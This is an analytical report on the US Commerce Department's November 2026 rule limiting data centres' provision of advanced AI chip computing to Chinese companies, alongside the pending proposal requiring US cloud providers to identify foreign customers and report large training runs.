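The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The scandal may have affected the timing, but law firms had expected a rule on remote access for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule and could use it to answer criticism.

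### What section 744.24 covers

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also applies to re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS will review applications case by case.

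A movement of chips still triggers the controls, but BIS now considers the customers who will rent the chips as well as the company that receives them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the items the section covers, including the processors in category 3A090, the computers in 4A090, similar products that BIS classifies elsewhere because they contain encryption, and related software and technology. The section does not cover memory chips sold separately or weaker processors, such as the V100s and T4s in Azure's and AWS's China regions.

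In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who will rent the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres and exporters to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

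The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", though accounts of its scope differ. The BIS announcement mentions "third countries", while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in countries under an American arms embargo.

The rule probably does not cover data centres in the United States, because moving a server from California to Virginia is not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent restricted chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

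The section applies a headquarters test to customers, like the one for companies that buy chips. For example, Tencent's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so buying through an intermediary, as Shenzhen University did, would not avoid it.

### How much computing the threshold allows

An H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data centre could therefore provide 757 H200s to Chinese customers, with an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, and stay below the threshold. One more chip would raise the aggregate to 12,000,656.

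| Processor | TPP, approximate | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Amazon Trainium, second generation | 10,700 | About 1,120 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | About 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 335 |

Shenzhen University's account would have been far below the threshold. The 4,000 A100s in the larger tender had an aggregate TPP of nearly 20 million, well above it.

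A company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, with 757 H200s. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of processor time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. At that rate, 757 chips would take about five months. But they would be far too few for a company that trains its models on tens of thousands of processors.

TPP measures the chips' speed and doesn't account for how long a customer uses them. A company that rents 1,000 H200s for a weekend therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, despite getting far more computing.

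Providers cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the machines among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the total applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. The data centres in one AWS region probably meet that description, because Amazon designs them to work together. It is harder to tell whether two regions count as linked, because Amazon connects its regions with its own network but each can run without the others.

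### New uses for old chips

The licence requirement can also apply after a data centre has installed its chips. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H200s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance. The owner or operator needs a licence before renting them out, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

The EAR often exempt foreign-made goods if only a small share of their value is American, but Morrison Foerster notes that nobody can use this exemption if they know the covered items are going to a prohibited use. Building an American chip into a Malaysian server therefore does not free it from the rule.

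Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which BIS does not specify in its summary. These could include a refusal to license more chips, which would be a severe penalty for a company that has to replace its equipment every few years.

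Tencent apparently expects the rule to affect its existing contracts. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that everyone in China would have less advanced computing, "no matter when you actually started leasing" it abroad.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose videos. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exception could help ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But the same processors can also train a language model, and a provider that rents out whole machines may be unable to tell what a customer is using them for.

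### Three cases

In each case below, suppose Amazon's technology runs on 1,000 H200s, all of them for rent, with an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

| Location and customers | Licence needed because of the destination? | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing region, Chinese companies | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore region, the same Chinese companies | No, if the shipment meets the conditions for American companies | Yes |
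| Beijing region, only the Chinese subsidiary of a German manufacturer | Yes | Unclear |

The new section adds little for chips shipped to Beijing. The exporter already needs a licence to send them to China, and the January 2026 policy already requires an account of how the recipient will screen remote users. The new section also would not make a more powerful chip easier to export. BIS would review a shipment of B200s case by case under section 744.24, but the presumption of denial for China would still apply.

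The government wrote the rule for the case of Amazon's Singapore region. Before November 2026, Amazon could import the chips there and rent all of them to Chinese companies without a licence. The headquarters test for buyers did not apply, because Amazon received the chips and is based in Seattle.

Amazon can still import the chips without a licence if it has no such customers, because American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries. They must file monthly reports to use the exemption, according to Stan.

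That exemption covers only what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "the license requirement for these five countries", and Morrison Foerster describes it in the same way. Amazon would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it knew that Chinese companies would rent more than 757 of the H200s. The same limit would apply in its Tokyo or Frankfurt region, where the rule creates no new licence requirement based on the country.

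The German manufacturer is the hardest case. Its factory near Shanghai rents the machines through a subsidiary in China, whose ultimate parent is in Germany. The rule covers a company that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in China. The subsidiary is therefore a covered customer if its head office in Shanghai counts as its headquarters, but not if BIS looks only at the head office of the whole group.

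The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. But Sinnet, the operator, is based in Beijing and has administrative access, so BIS could argue that the data centre also provides computing to Sinnet. The manufacturer would gain little from winning this argument, because the exporter would still need a licence to send the chips to China.

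### Where the text leaves doubt

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. BIS's summary refers both to "an entity" and to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese firms each rented 160 H200s in Singapore, each firm's chips would have an aggregate TPP of about 2.5 million, but the total for all five would be about 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster seems to favour using the combined total, since it advises providers with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. On that reading, a large cloud region could exceed the limit even if all its Chinese customers were small.

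Cloud customers also start and stop machines from hour to hour, so the total could depend on whether a provider counts the machines in use, those customers have reserved, or the most they are allowed to rent. If a brief peak counts, a provider would need software that refuses the next Chinese customer before the total passes 12 million.

Some customers use a finished model without renting a machine. When Sichuan University sent questions to OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's chips produced the answers, but the university could not have used those chips to train its own model. This could be called "indirect access" to computing power. BIS writes that it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, which supports reading the rule broadly enough to cover this kind of use. Under that reading, providers would have to measure how much of a chip each question uses.

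The 90-day provision is also broad, referring to "any data center" that already provides a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. Read literally, it would include a data centre in Beijing whose Chinese owner lawfully bought 3,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022. BIS's announcement is about third countries, and BIS could hardly force that owner to apply, but it could treat the failure to apply as a reason to refuse licences later.

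BIS has published answers to common questions, which may settle some of these points. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may then revise the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the computing in linked sites.

### Whether it will slow Chinese AI

Tencent's reaction is good evidence that the rule will have some effect. Lau told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, and a company has little reason to exaggerate bad news to its investors. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but that it was still assessing the consequences.

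James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips and would lose access to a huge share of their computing. The timing makes this worse because Nvidia had just stopped shipping the H200 to China, so Chinese companies lost a legal source of chips at home while the United States was restricting their main alternative abroad.

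A Chinese company could evade the rule by renting through a firm that conceals its owners, or by renting 700 H200s from each of five unconnected providers. In the second case it would have 3,500 chips, but no data centre would exceed the threshold as long as each had few other Chinese customers.

Such a collection would be much better for running models than for training them. Training a large model requires thousands of processors to exchange results constantly, which is slow over ordinary connections between distant data centres, but a finished model can answer each question at a different site. The rule is therefore more likely to hinder the training of large models, the use BIS emphasises, than the services Chinese companies offer with models they already have.

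BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. BIS could also add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. These threats give governments such as Malaysia's a reason to watch their own data centres, although BIS would first have to discover who was using the machines. A licence requirement for five countries also gives BIS information it previously lacked on shipments to them.

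Critics argue that export controls encourage China to replace American chips. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and described the Chinese chip industry's progress as very fast. The argument has some merit, because a company that cannot rent Nvidia chips abroad has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's. But Beijing was already limiting H200 imports and steering companies towards Chinese processors before the rule appeared. The rule may therefore speed up a change the Chinese government wanted anyway, while denying Chinese companies better chips during the transition.

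The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion".

### Whether BIS had the authority

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Johnson. That law authorises controls on exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It does not mention renting a computer over a network, and BIS had distinguished renting from exporting in its opinions.

The government's best answer is that section 744.24 regulates shipments of chips according to their use, as export rules have long done. BIS can refuse to license a machine tool for a missile factory even though it does not regulate missile design itself. Similarly, it can ask how a data centre will use a server before the server leaves the United States. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the earlier position but does not completely overturn it.

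This answer works less well for chips already in place. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its machines to a new customer, the machines stay where they are. BIS can reply that an in-country transfer includes a change of end use within a foreign country. A provider could object that the end use has not changed, because the machines still do computing for paying customers, and that BIS itself had advised that those customers receive no export. The case for the 90-day provision is weaker still, because it applies to services that may not have changed at all.

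Johnson also questioned the procedure. Agencies normally publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect, and they often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. But the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the general law on agency procedure, including its requirements for advance comment and its usual route to court. A company could still sue by arguing that BIS had exceeded its powers, but seeking a licence or asking for changes would probably be easier.

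### Deals made before the rule

The rule also contains claims about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies rented before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". These claims matter because BIS can penalise past violations, and companies signed long contracts believing that renting was lawful.

The companies can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS also describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing ones did not go as far. And giving data centres 90 days to obtain a licence would make little sense if they had already needed one.

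BIS could answer that some deals were never ordinary renting. The headquarters test already required a licence for chips destined for a Chinese company, even outside China. Suppose a firm in Malaysia built a data centre to ByteDance's specifications, bought chips that ByteDance had chosen and let ByteDance use every machine for years. BIS could argue that the chips had been destined for ByteDance from the start and that the Malaysian firm owned them only on paper. It would be hard for BIS to argue this about a public cloud in which thousands of customers rent machines by the hour. The strength of its case therefore depends on the contract, and a penalty for every past rental would be difficult to defend.

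### Lost business

American cloud providers and data centres outside China may lose customers who were willing to pay for thousands of chips, and Nvidia may sell fewer processors as a result. The rule may also favour providers that use non-American equipment, such as a data centre in Malaysia with Huawei chips, although BIS's 2025 warning about those chips makes using them risky.

Providers may lose less than it first appears. They can still serve Chinese customers below the threshold, run recommender systems for them and apply for a licence to go above the threshold. When chips are scarce, providers can also rent them to someone else. This helps a company less if it built a data centre for one Chinese tenant in a place where few others need so much computing.

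The rule will probably burden large American cloud companies more through compliance work than through lost sales. They must find out who ultimately owns each customer, including those that buy through resellers, and keep a running total of what the Chinese ones use. A smaller provider with a few large tenants can do this by reading its contracts, but Amazon would have to do it for a region with many thousands of accounts.

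### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to restricted items, as well as exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, first introduced the bill in 2024. The House of Representatives passed that version in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

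The bill does not appear to have become law. The November rule still depends on movements of chips and changes in their use, and BIS probably wouldn't need this indirect method if it already had power over remote access. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it. If it lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

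The Act would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating chips that are already installed. BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, without having to show that a data centre had changed its use. It could also write rules for data centres in the United States, which section 744.24 apparently leaves out. The bill sets no threshold of its own, so BIS would still have to decide how much computing a Chinese company could rent without a licence.

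Opponents of the November rule may cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the authority it used, since Congress would not need to grant a power the agency already had. Supporters can answer that legislators often pass laws to remove doubt, and that courts give little weight to unenacted bills. The opponents' argument is strongest against the 90-day provision, which most resembles the direct control over renting that the bill would create.

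## The proposed customer identification rule for US cloud providers

A provider can obey the November 2026 rule on renting chips only if it knows who its customers are. Almost three years earlier, the US Commerce Department had proposed a much broader duty to identify customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who train certain large AI models. As of December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have adopted the rule or formally withdrawn it.

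### Two orders and an unfinished rule

The proposal grew out of two presidential orders with different purposes. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It was aimed at hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Some foreign resellers made this easier by keeping no record of who their customers were. The order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks and a procedure for blocking accounts.

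President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make American providers report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

Commerce published the proposal on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the AI reports. The identity checks still have a legal basis in the 2021 order. That order depends on a national emergency, which the president extended in March 2026 until 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

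The evidence that the rule is still only a proposal is good but indirect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed, but relies on a copy of the text from March 2025. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026) summarises Commerce's more recent agenda and does not list the proposal as planned, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only trade rules, but these include several on information technology, one of them about data centre transactions. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three BIS rules, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud proposal is probably still formally pending, with nobody actively working to finish it.

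### What a provider would have to do

Under the proposal, if a company in Shenzhen opened an account in Amazon's global cloud, Amazon would first ask for the names of the company and its "beneficial owners", the people who own at least 25 percent of it or have substantial control over it. Amazon would also collect addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account.

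Amazon would then verify the identities, using documents or another method suited to the risk. Its written procedures would have to set out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify them. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

Each year Amazon would certify its procedures to the Commerce Department, state how many customers it had and list its foreign resellers. It would not routinely give the department the names of ordinary customers. Amazon would keep the customer records, and investigators could obtain them with a legal demand.

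For training runs, however, Amazon would have to identify the customer to the Commerce Department within 15 days. Its report would include the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects the finished model's weights from theft.

Commerce left how much computing would make a model reportable to a later notice. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million processor hours on H800 chips, which could have supplied at most about 2 × 10^25 operations at full 8-bit speed. A Chinese company could therefore have trained V3 on American machines without triggering a report under the interim threshold.

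Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner, or for a whole country where many people used American cloud services for attacks. Each ban or restriction would last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it.

### Four sellers

Four definitions determine who has these duties.

- A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under US law, including its foreign branches, or anyone located in the United States.
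- A US IaaS provider is a US person that offers any IaaS product.
- A US IaaS product is one that a US person owns, or one that someone operates in the United States.
- A foreign reseller is a foreign person that has opened an IaaS account in order to supply the service to someone else.

Applied to the companies in this market, they give these results:

| Seller | US IaaS provider? | Foreign reseller? |
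|---|---|---|
| US parent, such as Microsoft or Amazon | Yes, including for sales to foreigners | No |
| The parent's foreign branch | Yes, because it is legally part of the parent | No |
| The parent's subsidiary incorporated in China | No | Only if it resells computing from an account with a US provider |
| Licensed operator using the parent's software, such as Sinnet or 21Vianet | No | Probably not, but the wording is unclear |

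The branch matters little in mainland China, where only a locally registered company can hold the telecom licence.

BIS explicitly excluded foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. If Microsoft ran a region in Shanghai through a wholly owned Chinese company, that company would not have to identify its customers under the American rule. The service might still be a "US IaaS product" if owning it through a subsidiary counts, but the duties apply to US providers, and the subsidiary would not be one. To impose them on Microsoft, Commerce would have to show that Microsoft itself was offering the service.

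The Justice Department's Data Security Program also treats such a subsidiary as foreign, but that status leads to restrictions under the program, whereas it exempts the subsidiary from a duty under the cloud proposal.

Amazon's Beijing subsidiary would become a foreign reseller under the proposed rule if it opened an account with its American parent and sold Chinese customers access to machines in Oregon. Amazon would then have to make the subsidiary run its own identity checks and certify them every year.

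It is harder to tell whether Sinnet and 21Vianet are resellers. Each is a Chinese company that sells a service built on American software. A reseller needs an account, which the proposal defines as a formal business relationship for providing IaaS products, meaning processing, storage, networks and similar resources. Amazon licenses software and expertise to Sinnet, which runs the machines itself. On this reading, Sinnet sells computing it produces rather than reselling Amazon's.

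Commerce could answer that the product is the whole AWS service, that Amazon owns the intellectual property in it, and that Amazon's agreement with Sinnet exists so that Sinnet can offer it to others. This stretches the definition, since a licence to run software provides no processing or storage. The argument would be more persuasive if the American company also owned the servers. Nobody has established who owns the servers behind Azure in China. If Microsoft's US parent owned them and let 21Vianet rent them out, the arrangement would look much more like an account. If Microsoft's China subsidiary owned them, 21Vianet would be getting its computing from a foreign company, which would weaken the argument again.

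If Sinnet were a reseller under the proposed rule, Amazon would have to give Commerce a copy of Sinnet's identification procedures within ten days of a request. If Amazon knew that Sinnet had failed to correct a defect in those procedures, Amazon would have to end the reselling relationship within 30 days. AWS in Beijing could not continue without Sinnet, which operates it.

### Real-name checks in China

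Chinese law already requires the operators to identify their customers. Amazon Web Services says that a company must provide a valid Chinese business licence and contact details to get an account in either of its China regions, and that a representative then follows up. 21Vianet makes similar checks for Azure.

These checks do not collect all the information the American proposal would require. A Chinese business licence gives the company's name, registered address and legal representative, but not its shareholders. It shows whom the authorities can hold responsible in China. The proposal would require providers to identify the people who control the company, because a hacker or a sanctioned firm may use a new company to hide its identity. An operator can look up a customer's registered shareholders, but may have to follow a chain of companies to find the person who controls the customer.

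Sinnet must give its customer identification records to the Chinese police on demand, but it has no matching duty to tell Amazon or the US Commerce Department who its customers are. An American investigator may therefore know less about a customer of AWS in Beijing than a Chinese police officer does, even though an American company wrote the software.

### What the American company could learn

Microsoft and Amazon probably know something about the business in their China regions without asking for customer files. Microsoft can see Azure's income through the escrow account it shares with VNET, and its engineers help premium customers. But it might not learn from either who controls a customer or what that customer is computing.

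The most useful record is how many hours each customer rents each type of chip. Cloud companies need it for billing, and it can be used to estimate roughly how large a model the customer could have trained. In a China region, the operator bills the customers, so it holds this record. The American company's software may also send usage data back to the company, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon has publicly described this.

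A parent company might not need customer records to tell whether a region could host the largest training runs. An Nvidia V100, one of the processors that Azure and AWS have offered in mainland China, performs at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than 25,000 of them running at full speed for a year. If Amazon knew that a region had only a few thousand such chips, it could rule out a reportable run there without inspecting customers' workloads.

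That method can show that no customer could have trained such a model, but it cannot identify a customer who might have. The American company would need the operator's cooperation to get names, payment details and internet addresses, or would have to collect them secretly through its software. Collecting them secretly would contradict Microsoft's promise that it has no access to customer data, and would probably break Chinese law.

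China's Data Security Law could make it difficult for even a willing operator to cooperate, because it bans transferring data to foreign law enforcement agencies without approval. Chinese regulators would have good grounds for applying the ban, since one stated purpose of the US proposal is to make it easier for law enforcement to request customer records.

A duty on the parent could therefore work in a China region only through a contract, with the parent refusing to supply its software unless the operator shared the information. The conditions on chip licences work similarly, since an exporter that cannot describe how the Chinese recipient screens its customers may not get a licence. But BIS can apply that pressure before a chip leaves the United States. Under a cloud rule, Amazon would have to threaten to withhold software from a partner that already has the machines, the customers and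 the Chinese licence.

### The case for knowing the customer

The idea of identifying cloud customers as part of AI policy comes partly from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a version for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. At the time, American providers had no duty to verify who was renting their chips.

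They argue that renting out computing gives the United States more control than selling chips. Once a chip reaches China, the US government can't take it back or be sure how its owner will use it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful system. A cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut the customer off. The government could therefore leave small users alone and restrict only those whose use became large enough to cause concern.

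For that reason they oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they think would make American companies lose business and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. Instead, they would have providers check customers whose total computing exceeds a threshold, report those that match a high-risk profile, and deny large amounts of computing to companies on the Entity List. The threshold would change as training methods improved.

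Egan and Heim also see benefits unrelated to China. The government would learn who was training the most capable models and could use that to check whether AI companies were keeping their safety promises. If it later required safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, cloud providers could check that their customers complied.

The argument is convincing for a data centre that an American company runs in Virginia or Singapore, but it mostly fails for a China region. The chips there are already in China and a Chinese company controls access to them, so from the American point of view they are more like chips that have been sold than chips that are for rent. Amazon could withhold updates and support, which would hurt Sinnet over time, but that is much slower than closing an account.

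The scheme is also narrower than Commerce's. It was meant to affect only the heaviest users of AI chips, whereas Commerce would check every foreign customer, including someone on a free trial who rents no AI chips. Commerce chose that breadth to catch hackers, who need very little computing. The case for monitoring large training runs therefore supports the reports much better than it supports universal identity checks, but the presidential order behind the reports is no longer in force.

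### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Commerce estimated that American companies would together spend between about $271,000 and $172 million a year on compliance. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the low figure, it assumed that the rule would affect about 25 providers. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 American telecom resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud services. The high figure works out to about $93,000 per company.

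That would be trivial for Amazon but could be serious for a small reseller. Commerce responded by letting American resellers adopt the identification procedures of the provider whose service they sell. It declined to give small companies a full exemption because hackers could move to them. This response is reasonable. However, the estimate leaves out what foreign resellers would spend and any business that American providers would lose. Commerce also could not quantify the benefits.

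Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, since a skilled hacker can use a stolen identity. Commerce would let providers choose their methods and update them every year, which may help but does not remove the problem. A false identity is probably less useful to a company that wants thousands of processors for months, because the company has to negotiate a contract and make large payments, which give the provider more chances to notice something wrong.

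Commenters asked Commerce to respect the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law. Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and would require providers to limit which employees could see the records. It also maintained that these laws either didn't protect the information or exempted it. That claim is too confident when applied to European customers, because names and internet addresses can be personal data, and a duty under American law is not by itself a "legal obligation" that justifies processing under the GDPR. A provider would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse.

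Egan and Heim say their scheme would need no privacy trade-off because providers already record how much computing each customer uses. That argument works for usage, but providers would often have to collect new information to check who owns a customer.

The last objection is that foreign customers would take their business elsewhere. Commenters raised this concern about Commerce's power to block accounts, and BIS promised to weigh any competitive harm before using that power. The promise does not address the loss of customers who leave because they dislike the ordinary checks. Egan and Heim propose reducing the risk by exempting small users and persuading other countries to adopt similar rules, although Chinese providers would be unlikely to follow an American scheme.

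Customers might be able to avoid the proposed rule without leaving the American company. The definition of a US provider excludes foreign subsidiaries, so a company could have a subsidiary abroad own the servers and sign the contracts. The reseller rules would still apply if the subsidiary resold its parent's computing, but apparently not if it sold its own. The November 2026 rule is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the chips in a data centre abroad regardless of who owns the data centre's operator. It probably does not cover data centres in the United States, where Commerce's unfinished proposal would at least have required providers to find out who was renting the machines.
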